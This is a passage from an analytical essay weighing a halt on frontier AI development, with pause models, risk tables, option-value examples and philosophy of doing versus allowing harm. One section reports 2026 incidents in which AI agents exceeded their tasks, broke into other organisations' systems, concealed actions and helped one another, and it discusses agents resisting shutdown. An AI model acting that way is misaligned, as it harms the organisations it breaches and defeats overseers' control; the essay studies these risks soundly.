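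When safety research works, the value of a month's pause is the protection that the month's research adds, multiplied by the danger still ahead, minus the danger during the pause. At the start this is 0.086 × 1.386 − 0.002, or about 0.117 of cumulative hazard. The value turns negative at month 15.9, when little danger remains for new research to prevent and the current model is dangerous. A 12-month pause at the start cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 40 percent. The 40 percent is an assumption, because Gan chose the productivity of research to reproduce the AI Futures Project's judgement of what strict regulation could achieve.

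Gan notes that others put the risk far below 75 percent. The table below shows the results of the same pause if every hazard in the scenario shrinks in proportion. The last two columns give the totals that the example halts must beat, with the danger from rivals reduced by the same factor.

| Risk at full speed | Removed if research achieves nothing | Removed if research works as assumed | Joint halt must remove | Solo halt must remove |
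|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 4.7 points | 35 points | 1.3 points | 7.5 points |
| 10% | 1.2 points | 6.2 points | 0.6 points | 1.5 points |
| 2% | 0.25 points | 1.3 points | 0.2 points | 0.3 points |

In every row, the joint halt passes whether or not research works, while the solo halt passes only if research works. Gan's model matches these halts only roughly. Its pause lasts a year and begins at a particular stage of development, and a halt that started today might begin some time before that stage. The model treats the rival only as a fixed limit on delay, and it assumes that labs obey the rules and that computing power grows at the same pace whatever regulators do.

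### Using inputs that nobody can defend

No defensible value exists for most of these inputs, so none of the results is a forecast. But a break-even figure lets readers judge the joint halt without estimating how likely an AI catastrophe is. They need to decide whether two years of safety research would remove more than about 6 percent of the danger, if the danger is near 10 percent. Evidence can help answer that question, including records of what researchers achieve during short pauses such as OpenAI's in September.

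Gan uses the same idea to ask when a regulator can guarantee both a cap on the monthly hazard and a delay of no more than a year. The regulator doesn't need to know how productive safety research is, only to rule out very low values. In the scenario, no policy can guarantee both unless the regulator can rule out productivity below 57 percent of the assumed level. If it can rule out productivity below 69 percent, it can guarantee both by putting all computing power into safety for a year and then resuming development, though customers lose 13 percent of the value of five years of AI services. It is unclear whether any policy can guarantee both between those thresholds.

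A model cannot settle the matter when the plausible range for an estimate lies on both sides of the break-even point. The solo halt breaks even if research removes about 15 percent of the AI risk in a year. The example assumed 10 percent, but nobody could show that 10 is right and 20 is wrong. Adding 0.007 for pandemics to 0.5 for rivals also adds no useful precision when the 0.5 could easily be 0.2 or 2.

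Writing the argument as a model makes its assumptions harder to hide. A critic who quotes Bostrom's 97 percent is also assuming that AI will let people live for 1,400 years and that the alternative is never to build it. A supporter who quotes ten million years of delay is assuming that humanity would otherwise last a billion years. Binder's rule assumes that one actor decides for everyone, which is close to true under a joint halt but false under a solo one.

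None of these models has a term for political freedom, and none can represent a danger that nobody has thought of, but both still matter. For the dangers the models do cover, the most useful thing to measure is how much a year of safety research lowers the risk from the next AI model. Gan reaches the same conclusion and notes that nobody has measured this yet.

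## Judging which risks are more speculative and which are recoverable

Adding up percentage points treats the dangers of halting and the dangers of continuing as the same kind of thing. Many supporters of a halt say they differ, because the dangers of halting are more speculative and so deserve less weight, and because governments can lift a halt that proves to be a mistake but nobody can undo extinction. Either claim, if it held up, would give a defender of the rule the relevant difference they need between halting and continuing.

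### Four checks for speculation

People tend to call a risk speculative when they already doubt it, so the word settles little unless it means the same thing on both sides. Four questions make it more precise:

- Does anyone know how the harm would come about?
- Have people seen smaller cases of it, or its early steps?
- How many steps between the act and the catastrophe has nobody yet observed?
- Do forecasters give similar answers?

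The number of unobserved steps matters because each may fail. If each step independently has a 50 percent chance of holding, a chain with two such steps holds 25 percent of the time and a chain with four only about 6 percent. But a critic can make any chain look longer by dividing it into smaller steps, so a fair count has to divide every chain at the same level of detail.

### Loss of control and misuse

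In 2026, AI agents at OpenAI and Anthropic went beyond their tasks and broke into other organisations' computer systems, and some concealed what they were doing. The AI risk researcher Ajeya Cotra thought OpenAI's incident was "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover" (quoted in Import AI, 2026), partly because agents often helped one another when this didn't help with their own tasks. Hall's *AI insiders fear extinction. Security experts see a familiar fight* reports a calmer view from Artem Dinaburg of the cybersecurity company Trail of Bits, who regards the cases so far as mostly security incidents and thinks better security practices may be the more attainable place to start. Anthropic first blamed test set-ups that it had mistakenly left connected to the internet, but after finding a fourth case it put more emphasis on its models' biased reasoning and recklessness.

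The incidents show that agents can pursue aims their developers did not give them, cooperate and get past controls. Loss of control has two further steps that have not been observed, in which agents hold out against people trying to shut them down and then kill on a large scale. OpenAI's models were also taking a cybersecurity test, so their task already involved hacking. Cotra's "more than 50%" describes how far along the path the agents got, not the probability that others will complete it, and the remaining steps may be the hardest.

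Forecasters disagree widely about the chance that AI causes human extinction. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, puts it above 10 percent within a decade, according to Hall. 80,000 Hours' *Why experts and forecasters disagree about AI risk* (2024) reports that in an earlier forecasting tournament, AI experts gave an average of 3 percent by 2100 and superforecasters (people with a strong record of prediction) gave 0.38 percent. Forecasters agree more about smaller disasters. Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, a survey from May and June 2026, asked about an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage by 2050. The median expert gave it 62 percent and the median superforecaster 70 percent.

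Misuse has a simpler mechanism, in which someone who wants to do harm asks a model for help, and it already has precursors. *New warnings about the risks of AI to humanity* (Veiga, 2026) reports that Anthropic said in September it had blocked attempts to use its models for cyberattacks and for research that could have led to biological weapons. In 2025 Anthropic reported that hackers, very probably a Chinese state-sponsored group, had used its AI to attack about 30 companies and government agencies. But nobody has seen a model give decisive help to someone making a dangerous pathogen in a laboratory, and no attacker's pathogen has spread around the world. A deliberate pandemic that killed millions would need both of these things to happen. Extinction would also need the disease to reach and kill everyone, including people on remote islands.

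These two dangers may not be the only ones. The philosopher Vredenburgh, drawing on work by Atoosa Kasirzadeh, separates decisive risks, in which an abrupt event destroys humanity, from accumulative risks, in which the widespread use of AI slowly weakens connected systems until a shock makes them collapse. Vredenburgh compares accumulative risk to a financial crisis, since banks can run down their reserves for years without visible trouble before one begins. Because looking for precursors works badly in such cases, Vredenburgh recommends stress tests like those that central banks run. A halt would do little about this danger, because existing models would stay in use and could keep spreading through companies and governments.

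### The dangers of halting under the same checks

Pandemics are the best-documented danger of either halting or continuing AI development. The argument that a halt could lead to millions of pandemic deaths has only one unobserved step, which is that stronger AI would have supplied a defence in time. For extinction, the argument also needs someone to make a pathogen that spreads worldwide and kills everyone, and neither of those steps has been observed.

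The survey gives an indirect hint about whether experts expect AI to supply such defences. Experts estimated the chance that a catastrophe would kill more than a tenth of humanity within five years, at some point before 2100. If AI progress is rapid, the median estimate is 15 percent from all causes and 10 percent from AI, which leaves about 5 percent for other causes. If progress is slow, the median estimate for AI is 2 percent, and the median expert attributes roughly 30 percent of the total risk to AI, which again leaves about 5 percent for other causes. Medians don't strictly add and divide in this way, but the estimates give no sign that these experts expect rapid progress to make other catastrophes much rarer. They may think differently about smaller disasters, and the Forecasting Research Institute planned to ask about AI's benefits in its next survey.

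For a lost lead to end in loss of control, a rival has to overtake the leader because of the halt, its model has to be more dangerous than the one the leader would have built, and then the two unobserved steps of loss of control itself have to follow. The evidence about the first part of this chain is fairly good. The Council on Foreign Relations' *How 2026 Could Decide the Future of Artificial Intelligence* puts the American lead over China at seven months, within the range of four to eight months used for the solo halt. But experts the Council surveyed for *How Experts Think AI Will Change the Global Balance of Power* had little confidence in their forecasts of whether a few actors or many will have frontier AI by 2035.

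The risk of stagnation depends on the same steps as the risk of delayed defences, plus two more. Governments would have to keep the halt in place for generations, and research would have to stall worldwide without stronger AI. Research productivity is falling, which is a real precursor to stagnation, but no society on record has brought the whole world to a standstill.

| Risk | Known mechanism | Observed precursors | Unobserved steps to millions of deaths | Unobserved steps to extinction | Agreement among forecasters |
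|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **From continuing** | | | | | |
| Loss of control | Partial | Strong for the early steps | 2 | 2 | Weak, except on smaller disasters |
| Misuse | Strong | Partial | 2 | 3 | Weak, except on smaller disasters |
| **From halting** | | | | | |
| Delayed defences | Strong | Strong for pandemics, none for AI stopping one | 1 | 3 | Weak |
| Lost lead | Partial | Partial | 4 | 4 | Partial on the size of the lead, weak on its effects |
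| Stagnation | Partial | Partial | 3 | 5 | Weak |

The grades are judgements, and the step count for loss of control is the most debatable. It includes no extra step for extinction because AI agents that nobody could stop might hunt for survivors, which a virus cannot do.

On these grades, supporters of a halt are right that a lost lead and stagnation are more speculative than loss of control. They are wrong to say the same of delayed defences if the harm is millions of deaths. A lost lead is speculative largely because loss of control is, so anyone who dismisses a lost lead as speculative must also dismiss part of the case for halting. Disagreement among forecasters hardly separates the two sides, although supporters of the rule cite it more than any other feature.

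The search for precursors is also somewhat unfair to the critics, because investigators can document an AI agent breaking into a company but can hardly trace deaths to a vaccine's delay. A well-supported danger can still be small, as the estimate for delayed pandemic defences showed.

### Waiting in order to learn

Arrow and Fisher's 1974 work on keeping options open, and a paper Claude Henry published separately that year, give a precise version of the claim that a halt is recoverable. Fisher (1997), in *Investment under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, restates their model in two periods. Someone who waits can still clear a forest in the second period, after learning more about its value, but someone who clears it in the first cannot restore it. The value of being able to decide after learning is called option value, and it is never negative.

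Suppose, with invented figures, that a stronger AI model has a 90 percent chance of being safe. A safe model brings a benefit of 10 in each period of use, and a dangerous one causes a single loss of 100. Training it now gives two periods of benefit if it is safe, so the expected value is

0.9 × 20 − 0.1 × 100 = 8.

If developers wait one period, and safety research is certain to reveal by then whether the model is safe, they will train it only if it is safe. The expected value of waiting is therefore 0.9 × 10 = 9. Waiting has the higher expected value, even though it gives up half the benefits.

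The result changes if the research has a 50 percent chance of giving an answer instead of 100 percent. Without an answer, training in the second period has an expected value of 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 100 = −1, so developers should not train the model, and they receive nothing. Waiting is then worth 0.5 × 9 = 4.5, and training now is better. In this example, waiting is better only if the research has more than an 8 in 9 chance of success.

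Fisher makes the same general point that the option to postpone has value only because people learn by waiting. OECD's *Cost-Benefit Analysis and the Environment* adds that there can be an irreversible loss on each side. In climate policy, waiting saves money that governments couldn't recover once spent, but it may make warming permanent. Halting AI can also involve an irreversible loss on each side. Suppose that waiting also brings a 2 percent chance of a separate, equally large catastrophe that the model would have prevented. The table shows the result and repeats every case with a loss ten times as large.

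| | Loss of 100 | Loss of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Train now | 8 | −82 |
| Wait, and research is certain to give an answer | 9 | 9 |
| Wait, and research has a 50 percent chance of giving an answer | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| Wait, research is certain to give an answer, and waiting brings a 2 percent chance of another catastrophe | 6.8 | −11.2 |

With the larger loss, waiting is better than training now in every row. The chance of learning matters less, and the result depends mostly on the chance of disaster, which here is 10 percent for training now and 2 percent for waiting. If waiting carried more than about a 9 percent chance of the other catastrophe, training now would again be better.

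It is uncertain how much developers would learn during a halt. In *Technology Speed Limits*, Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026) distinguish learning by doing, which comes from scaling a technology up, from learning by waiting, which happens as time passes. A halt gives up learning by doing on stronger models. Koh and Sanguanmoo find that when a regulator doesn't know how a company learns, the safest policy is a speed limit that the regulator adjusts as evidence arrives. This limit can be zero for a while, so their result doesn't rule out a halt, but it counts against one whose length is fixed in advance.

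Gan's scenario illustrates how much researchers might need to learn during a halt. In it, safety research has to make the final model about 57 times less dangerous to meet a limit on monthly risk. Even with all of a lab's computing power, research takes 2.9 months to halve the danger, so this would take at least 17 months, which is longer than the solo halt but shorter than the joint one.

Studies of environmental decisions disagree about how large option value is. The OECD chapter cites work on forests in Costa Rica, where option value justified more conservation but mattered much less than ordinary questions such as how to value the forest's global benefits. It also cites a survey of 158 people about cleaning up a lake in Iowa, in which the value of waiting to learn came to more than three quarters of what people would pay. Neither result transfers easily to AI, but together they are a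 reason not to assume that option value is decisive.

### The argument from ruin

Some people think extinction is so bad that we shouldn't weigh it against benefits at all. Taleb, Read and colleagues (2014) make the best-known argument for this in *The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)*. They reserve the precautionary principle for ruin, meaning harm that spreads through a whole system and leaves it unable to recover, and they recommend ordinary cost-benefit analysis for everything else. Where ruin is possible, they would forbid an act unless scientists were nearly certain it was safe. They apply this to genetically modified crops, which they want to limit severely, but not to nuclear power, because they consider its possible harm more limited and better understood.

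Taleb and colleagues base part of their argument on repetition. A 1 in 10,000 risk of ruin may seem worth taking once, but anyone who accepts it once has the same reason to accept it again. After 10,000 such risks the chance of ruin is about 63 percent, and after 46,000 it is 99 percent. They also argue that the harm from ruin is infinite, because ruin destroys everything that would have followed. Any probability above zero multiplied by an infinite harm is infinite, so no finite benefit can outweigh the risk.

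The symmetry would break if AI could cause ruin and a halt could cause only ordinary harm. Humanity can recover from a recession, or even a pandemic like that of 1918, but it might not recover from an engineered pandemic or a permanent dictatorship. If halting and continuing each have some chance of ruin, both have infinite expected harm and the calculation can't rank them. Choosing the option with the lower probability of ruin would require the estimates that the argument was meant to avoid. Taleb and colleagues do allow people to ignore some risks as practically zero, because the Earth has survived billions of years of natural variation. But that record, like humanity's own survival record, only supports a limit on natural dangers, not engineered ones.

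The repetition argument also has a gap, because it assumes that the risk stays the same each time. If a 1 in 10,000 risk halved with every new step, the total could never exceed 2 in 10,000. Whether AI is more like the constant risk or the shrinking one depends on whether safety research keeps up. A world without stronger AI also faces a repeated risk, since each year brings another chance of an engineered pandemic.

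Vredenburgh identifies a related problem, building on the philosopher Johanna Thoma. A precautionary principle that applies above some level of risk can permit each choice in a series but forbid the series as a whole. Suppose it forbids anything with more than a 1 percent chance of catastrophe, and each new AI model adds 0.5 percent. It permits each model individually but forbids twenty models together, which carry a risk of about 9.5 percent. Vredenburgh doubts that politicians will consider the whole series, given how they have handled climate change. The same problem applies to a halt, since renewing it for one more year might add little risk while twenty renewals could add a lot. A fair comparison therefore uses the same scope for development and for a halt. If one new model is compared with a permanent halt, or a one-year halt with all future models, the option judged over the wider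 scope will look reckless.

Ruin arguments also depend on what humanity would otherwise face. If an asteroid were approaching and only superintelligence could deflect it, refusing to build superintelligence would lead to ruin. In *Upper Bounds on Tolerable Uncertainty and Risk*, Zamalloa-Chion (2025) denies that any looming existential threat leaves superintelligence as the only hope, and concludes that tolerance for risk should be far lower than in engineering. Engineers considered a 1 in 16 yearly chance of collapse unacceptable for a single New York skyscraper, Citicorp Center.

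The denial is convincing about pandemics, because air filters, DNA screening and narrow AI offer protection without superintelligence. But critics can still make the weaker claim that stronger AI would lower some of the remaining risks. The denial also doesn't cover the case where the looming threat is someone else's superintelligence, which is what people who fear losing the lead worry about.

### What lifting a halt would and would not undo

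Supporters call a halt recoverable because the policy can be reversed. Continuing can be reversed too, since a government that permits AI training today can forbid it tomorrow. But the effects of either policy may be permanent, so the fair comparison is between the consequences of halting and the consequences of continuing.

Lifting a halt would not bring back people who died in a pandemic during the halt. Their deaths are as final for them as extinction would be, but humanity can recover from an ordinary pandemic because the survivors can rebuild and have children. Someone who gives this difference great weight, as Taleb and colleagues do, can call the delay recoverable without denying that people would die because of it.

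The United States could probably recover a lost lead in many cases, because its developers would still have far more computing power than their rivals after a one-year halt. That advantage may not last, since the Council on Foreign Relations estimated that looser American rules on chip exports could advance China's domestic AI computing power by two to three years in 2026 alone. The loss would become permanent if a rival used its new lead to automate research and pull further ahead, or to dominate other countries politically.

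The worry about permanent political harm also applies to continuing AI development. If AI progress is rapid, the median expert in the Forecasting Research Institute's survey sees roughly a 25 percent chance that two of today's eight largest democracies will become authoritarian by 2040. Without that assumption, the median forecast is little change. A critic who fears that enforcing a halt would lead to tyranny should count this danger too.

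Finally, governments may never decide to lift a halt, as the German reactors showed. Martin describes fatalism in the AI industry, where many people think that someone will eventually build any technology that is possible, and that an indefinite pause is therefore impractical. If they are right, a halt is unlikely to become permanent, but it would also prevent less.

### Where the symmetry breaks

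One simple version of Steel's knowledge condition limits the number of unobserved steps. The table shows which acts this rule would forbid under different limits, based on the counts above.

| Most unobserved steps allowed | If the harm is millions of deaths | If the harm is extinction |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Halting only | Neither |
| 2 | Both | Continuing only |
| 3 or more | Both | Both |

The rule treats halting and continuing differently in two cases. With a strict limit and a concern for mass death, it forbids only halting, because pandemics have already killed millions. With a limit of two steps and a concern for extinction alone, it forbids only continuing. The second result depends on counting loss of control as two unobserved steps, which is debatable. If killing everyone is a separate step for AI, as it is for a pathogen, the chain has three, and the rule treats halting and continuing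 alike at every limit in the extinction column.

Considering which harms are recoverable can help in choosing between halting and continuing AI development when comparing the number of risks on each side does not. It favours a joint halt if researchers learn something useful while they wait, only extinction or a permanent loss of freedom counts as unrecoverable, and the agreement makes the halt hard to renew. Even then, the remaining dangers, such as an engineered pandemic or a hidden AI project, could cause permanent harm, so the decision-maker has to judge whether they are less likely than an AI catastrophe.

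Whether American developers could recover from a solo halt depends largely on when it starts. If AI is still far from automating research, they can probably catch up with a rival that overtakes them during the year. If AI is close to automating research, even a few months' lead could grow too fast for anyone to catch up. But that is also when supporters most want a halt, because they expect the risk of losing control to rise fastest then.

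## Deciding whether imposing a risk is worse than failing to remove one

A defender of a halt can argue that continuing AI development would be worse than halting it, even if both carried the same chance of catastrophe. A company that trains a dangerous model creates a danger and exposes people to it without their consent, whereas a company that stops training withholds a benefit and so fails to remove dangers that already existed, such as pandemics.

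This argument works only if doing harm is worse than allowing it, if imposing a risk of harm is likewise worse than allowing one, and if halting AI development counts as allowing a risk rather than imposing one. The last condition is doubtful when a government enforces the halt.

### Doing harm and allowing it

In *Doing and Allowing Harm*, Woollard describes a boulder rolling towards a man, Bob. A driver may refuse to block it with their car if doing so would kill them, but may not push a boulder towards Bob to save their own life. Bob dies and the driver lives in both cases, so something other than the outcome must explain why only the refusal is permissible.

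The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doing vs. Allowing Harm* sets out several accounts of the distinction between doing and allowing harm. For Philippa Foot, someone who starts or sustains the sequence of events leading to a harm does harm, while someone who fails to stop it merely allows harm. Foot thought this mattered because a right against interference is generally stronger than a right to help. Warren Quinn drew the distinction by whether a person's most direct contribution to the harm is an action or a failure to act. Quinn argued that if others were allowed to injure someone whenever they stood to gain more than that person lost, the person's body would in effect belong to the community.

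Fiona Woollard combines these ideas. She argues that people's bodies and belongings are truly theirs only if others may not damage them and are not entitled to use them whenever the need arises. Pushing the boulder violates the first protection, and a duty to block it would violate the second. On all three accounts, a company does harm if it trains a model that escapes and kills people, and allows harm if it never trains a model that would have found a vaccine.

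Shelly Kagan argues that nobody can draw the line between doing and allowing harm in a way that both fits people's judgements and explains why the line matters. Under one test, an agent does harm if the harm would not have happened had the agent never existed. Kagan imagines a new king who refuses food to his starving younger brother. Without the king, the brother would have inherited the throne and eaten well, so by this test the king killed him, though the king clearly let him die. If the test instead asks whether the harm would have happened had the agent acted differently, every case of allowing harm counts as doing it.

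In a 1972 essay on famine, Peter Singer argued that people who can prevent something very bad without giving up anything comparably important ought to do so, however far away the victim is, just as a passer-by ought to ruin their clothes to save a child from drowning in a shallow pond. Someone can accept this and still think that killing is worse than letting die, but "we only withheld a benefit" becomes a poor excuse for not helping. For AI, whether Singer's principle requires developers to continue depends on the size of the risk, because continuing might cause extinction, which would sacrifice something comparably important.

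James Rachels compared a man who drowns his young cousin in the bath with one who plans to, but finds the boy already drowning and lets him die. The two men seem equally bad. Quinn's answer is that the distinction between doing and allowing harm concerns how much it takes to justify each, so a killing and a letting die can be equally bad when neither is justified. This version of the distinction is more useful for judging a halt, since both sides offer justifications. It implies that developers need stronger reasons to impose a danger than to leave an equal one in place.

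### From harm to a chance of harm

Most people who train AI models expect to harm nobody. In *Can a risk of harm itself be a harm?*, Rowe describes Beth, who drives home drunk and narrowly misses Adam, a pedestrian who never notices. On several plausible accounts, Beth wrongs Adam just by putting him in danger.

This suggests that people have a right not to be put in danger by others. But even a sober, careful driver puts pedestrians in some danger, so a strict right would forbid nearly everything people do. *A Right Against Risk Imposition and the Problem of Paralysis* examines two ways to weaken the right. One forbids only risks above a threshold, and the other permits imposing a risk if those who bear it are compensated. The paper finds serious practical problems with both. They work especially badly for frontier AI, because nobody can show whether the risk is above a threshold, and after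 an extinction there would be nobody to compensate. *Risk Impositions, Genuine Losses, and Reparability as a Moral Constraint* proposes that it is wrong to impose a risk of harm beyond what people could realistically repair, which would count strongly against building a model that might cause extinction.

The rights of the person who creates the risk matter too, and *Risk and Rights* (Steigleder, 2012) proposes principles that take account of both sides. Sven Ove Hansson suggested in 2003 that others may override a person's right not to be put at risk if the exposure is part of a fair social system of risk-taking that works to that person's advantage. Road traffic roughly meets this condition, since most people whom cars endanger also depend on cars. Frontier AI meets it less well, because a farmer without internet access faces the same chance of extinction as a shareholder in an AI company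 but benefits far less. Governments could narrow this gap by sharing the benefits, which would improve the case for continuing development but wouldn't make the models safer.

Another approach, contractualism, asks whether an action can be justified to each person it affects. Its supporters disagree about whether to judge this by people's prospects before the outcome is known or by what eventually happens to them. A risky but useful activity may improve nearly everyone's prospects, yet the people it kills have a complaint that small gains to others cannot outweigh. *The Luckless and the Doomed* (2018) argues that judging by what eventually happens remains defensible, even though it seems to prohibit many activities that people think are fine.

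Extinction makes this dispute less important, because nobody would be left to enjoy the gains, but people's prospects still differ beforehand. Suppose that a stronger AI has a 10 percent chance of killing everyone and otherwise gives each person five more years of life. If developers went ahead, a patient with two years left would gain, with 0.9 × 7 = 6.3 expected years. A child with 70 years left would lose, because the child's expected years would fall to 0.9 × 75 = 67.5. This weakens Bostrom's comparison of AI with risky surgery, since a surgeon can ask the one patient who bears both the risk and the benefit.

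### What people have agreed to

Consent can make a risk acceptable, as it does for a racing driver or a volunteer in a drug trial. Nobody has asked the world's population whether it accepts the risks of frontier AI, but there is some evidence of how people would answer.

An AP-NORC poll from October 2026 found that 64 percent of American adults, including majorities of both parties, thought AI was developing too fast, while 8 percent thought it was developing too slowly. In a Quinnipiac poll the month before, 73 percent were somewhat or very concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. These results make it hard to argue that Americans have tacitly accepted the risk. They don't show that Americans want a halt, since some may want only slower work or stricter rules. A 32-country Ipsos survey from the same year found people in Asia and Latin America more excited about AI, and people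 in Europe and North America more nervous.

Some people who build the models have made the same complaint. *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are "gambling with our lives"* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Jacob Coxon left Anthropic in September after three years of training research there and at OpenAI, because he thought neither company was acting responsibly. Samuel Marks, a colleague who stayed, wrote that companies keep building because of commercial pressure and fear of less responsible competitors. The word "gambling" fits in one respect, because the people running these companies are staking other people's lives as well as their own. The article also notes that both companies must describe their risks to investors before selling shares to the public. Investors who dislike those risks can decline to buy, but other people have no similar way to refuse them.

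On 12 November 2026, four nonprofits asked a San Francisco court to stop Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division from developing or deploying new models. The nonprofits argue in their complaint that "no other industry is allowed to treat its own development of unsafe products" as inevitable (Swenson, 2026, *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*). They accuse the companies of breaking California's unfair competition law by endangering public health and interfering with property such as computer systems.

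Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026) lists five practices that the plaintiffs call unlawful, including building AI that improves itself, building superintelligence, and deploying systems that can escape their developers' control. The plaintiffs also call this conduct a public nuisance, meaning an unreasonable interference with rights the public shares. This claim resembles the philosophical objection to imposing risk. No court had ruled by 13 November.

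The lawsuit is evidence that some people object, but only weak evidence of how many do. If the court granted the request, the result would resemble the solo halt, because the order would bind five American companies and leave foreign ones free to continue. This lawsuit claims that building AI is unlawful, but Bot Mutiny also mentions another in the American courts that accuses Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceX's AI division of illegally agreeing to slow it down.

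The consent argument for halting AI development is incomplete because nobody has asked people whether they accept the risks of a halt either. A supporter can reply that creating a danger requires consent in a way that leaving an existing one in place doesn't. But this reply holds only if halting counts as allowing harm rather than causing it.

### When a company stops

For a company, the assumption is reasonable. A company that decides not to train a model is like the driver who does not block the boulder. It would bear more responsibility if it withdrew a model that hospitals already rely on, but neither example halt requires that.

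It is less obvious that a company that continues developing AI does the harm itself. If a terrorist uses a model to make a pathogen, the terrorist is the killer. *Doing, Allowing, and the State* explains that, under ordinary morality and law, earlier contributors are to blame only for certain kinds of involvement, such as encouraging the killer or deliberately supplying the means. A company that sells access to millions of people and tries to block dangerous requests does neither. But in *The Paralysis Argument*, MacAskill and Mogensen (2019) deny that another person's choice always removes responsibility. In their example, an arms trader should refuse to sell weapons to a brutal dictator, even though the dictator would give the orders to kill and could buy the weapons elsewhere.

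The fact that someone else would make the sale does not excuse the arms trader. But the trader's refusal changes nothing for the victims, while a careful AI company may believe that its refusal would make a catastrophe more likely by leaving the work to less responsible competitors. The case shows only that "someone else will build it" is a poor excuse when the other builder is no more dangerous.

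When a company loses control of an AI, its own product directly causes the harm. Quinn thought that a passenger who could stop a train but lets it run over someone to reach their destination kills that person, because the train is acting on the passenger's behalf. An AI agent that does harm while carrying out a company's task is more like the train than like a terrorist. How the distinction applies to people who design and use machines is still unsettled, and Woollard argued in 2023 that it depends partly on norms that people have yet to establish.

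### When a government stops others

A government that permits frontier AI usually allows companies to create the danger and does not train the models itself. If it bans training, it stops companies from doing work that might have saved people. The principle that imposing a risk is worse than failing to remove one may therefore favour continuing when a government decides, even though it favoured a halt when a company did.

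Philosophers discuss this problem using cases in which someone withdraws protection or aid. In Jeff McMahan's example, a firefighter places a net under a person falling from a burning building, and that person's enemy pulls it away. The enemy seems to kill the person, whereas someone who cancels their own donation to a starving village before it goes out seems only to let people die. The table applies the main accounts of this distinction to a ban, assuming that stronger AI would have helped to prevent deaths from disease.

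| Philosophers | Removing protection from someone in danger | A government ban on AI training |
|---|---|---|
| Quinn, Jonathan Bennett | Always doing harm | Doing harm |
| Foot, Samuel Rickless | Always allowing harm, if the danger already exists | Allowing harm |
| McMahan | Allowing harm only if the agent supplied the protection, and it needs more from them or is not yet working | Doing harm, because companies supply the protection |
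| Matthew Hanser | Preventing a rescue, which is worse than allowing harm if the means of rescue belong to someone else | Worse than allowing harm |
| Christian Barry and Gerhard Øverland | Enabling harm, which is easier to justify than doing harm and harder than allowing it | In between |

On most of these accounts, a ban is harder to justify than a company's own decision to stop. But the accounts were developed for protection that already exists or is about to arrive. A ban on training stops people from developing protection that might never have worked, so any one patient's loss of protection is small and uncertain.

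A defender of the ban can also question whether the patients had a claim to that protection. Foot imagined a jeep driver who is hurrying to save five people from the tide and can reach them only by running over someone on the path. Most people think the driver must not go on. A police officer who stopped the jeep would not wrong the five, because they had no right to a rescue that killed someone else. If training a model wrongs the people it endangers, a government that forbids it is in the officer's position. But if the jeep had only a tiny chance of hitting anyone, the officer should probably let it pass. Whether the ban wrongs patients therefore depends on how dangerous the training is, so even with the distinction between imposing a risk and failing to remove one, that danger has to be estimated.

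Governments also restrict what people may do to protect themselves. *Doing, Allowing, and the State* compares this with tying the hands of someone who could have fought off an attacker, which would make whoever tied them complicit in the injury. The paper concludes that a state is not similarly complicit, because it limits private force fairly and for everyone's security, including that of the people it restricts. A joint halt could meet this standard if it made everyone safer. That is easier to show for a healthy child than for a patient who will die during the halt. It is hardest to show for people in other countries, who would bear some of the burden of an agreement they had no part in.

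### Whether the distinction applies to states

The legal scholars Cass Sunstein and Adrian Vermeule deny that governments can rely on the difference between doing and allowing. Their argument is about the death penalty and is separate from Sunstein's criticism of the precautionary principle. They claim that if each execution deterred 18 murders, a state that chose not to carry out an execution would be as causally involved in the 18 resulting deaths as it would have been in the execution.

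They argue that a state can't stand aside. They imagine two packages of policies against murder that differ only in that one includes the death penalty and leads to fewer deaths. The government arrests, tries and imprisons people under either package, so if it picks the one without executions, it knowingly chooses actions that lead to more deaths. They also argue that the state has a duty to protect its citizens, so those it fails to protect have as strong a complaint as those it kills.

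If imposing a risk is no worse than failing to remove one, a government should count deaths from a runaway model and deaths from a delayed vaccine equally, and compare only the totals. It should not favor either permitting or banning AI development because that choice seems passive.

*Doing, Allowing, and the State* accepts that both packages involve government activity but argues that activity is different from harm. The driver who stops for the person on the path also chooses an act that leaves more people dead, but does not kill the five. The distinction between doing and allowing harm differs from the one between acting and not acting, because avoiding harm often takes effort, as when a driver has to swerve. A halt would need inspectors, courts and monitoring, but this does not make it a harmful act.

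The paper accepts that government decisions affect who lives and dies, but points out that the same is true of banks, churches and sports clubs. If someone accidentally trips a traveller, who then misses a flight and is murdered in the airport, the murderer is responsible for the death. A bodyguard who must stop others from punching a client has an equally strong extra reason not to punch the client. Special duties therefore strengthen both the obligation to prevent harm and the obligation not to cause it, and leave their relative weight much the same.

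These are good replies, and the last is the most convincing because it accepts that states have special duties. But they don't give a government a reason to favour a halt. If Sunstein and Vermeule are right, the distinction between imposing a risk and failing to remove one gives a government's halt no advantage. If their critics are right, the extra weight given to imposing a risk may count against the halt, since several accounts treat the halt as the harmful act. The distinction favours a government's halt only if training itself wrongs people, as in the jeep case.

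### The paralysis argument

MacAskill and Mogensen raise a more general problem, which affects anyone who puts a strict bar on causing harm. Their argument has four steps:

1. Almost every act has large effects in the distant future that nobody can foresee. A drive to the supermarket slightly delays other drivers, which changes when some couples conceive and therefore which children exist. Those children will cause some deaths and prevent others, and so will their descendants.
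2. Nobody has reason to expect more harms than benefits from these effects, or the reverse.
3. Reasons against doing harm are stronger than reasons to provide an equal benefit, and stronger than reasons against allowing an equal harm.
4. The unforeseen harms therefore count for more than the unforeseen benefits, and people should do as little as possible.

To illustrate the third step, they imagine a pair of magic dice. Rolling them earns one dollar and is about equally likely to save a life or to kill someone. Most people who believe in a bar on causing harm would refuse to roll. If a death caused counts w times as much as a life saved, a roll that is equally likely to do either has an expected value of

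(1 − w) ÷ 2,

ignoring the dollar. This is negative whenever w is above 1. An act that will cause 1,000 deaths and prevent 1,000 others is worth 1,000 × (1 − w), so with w at 2 it counts as badly as letting 1,000 people die. Buying groceries can't make up for that.

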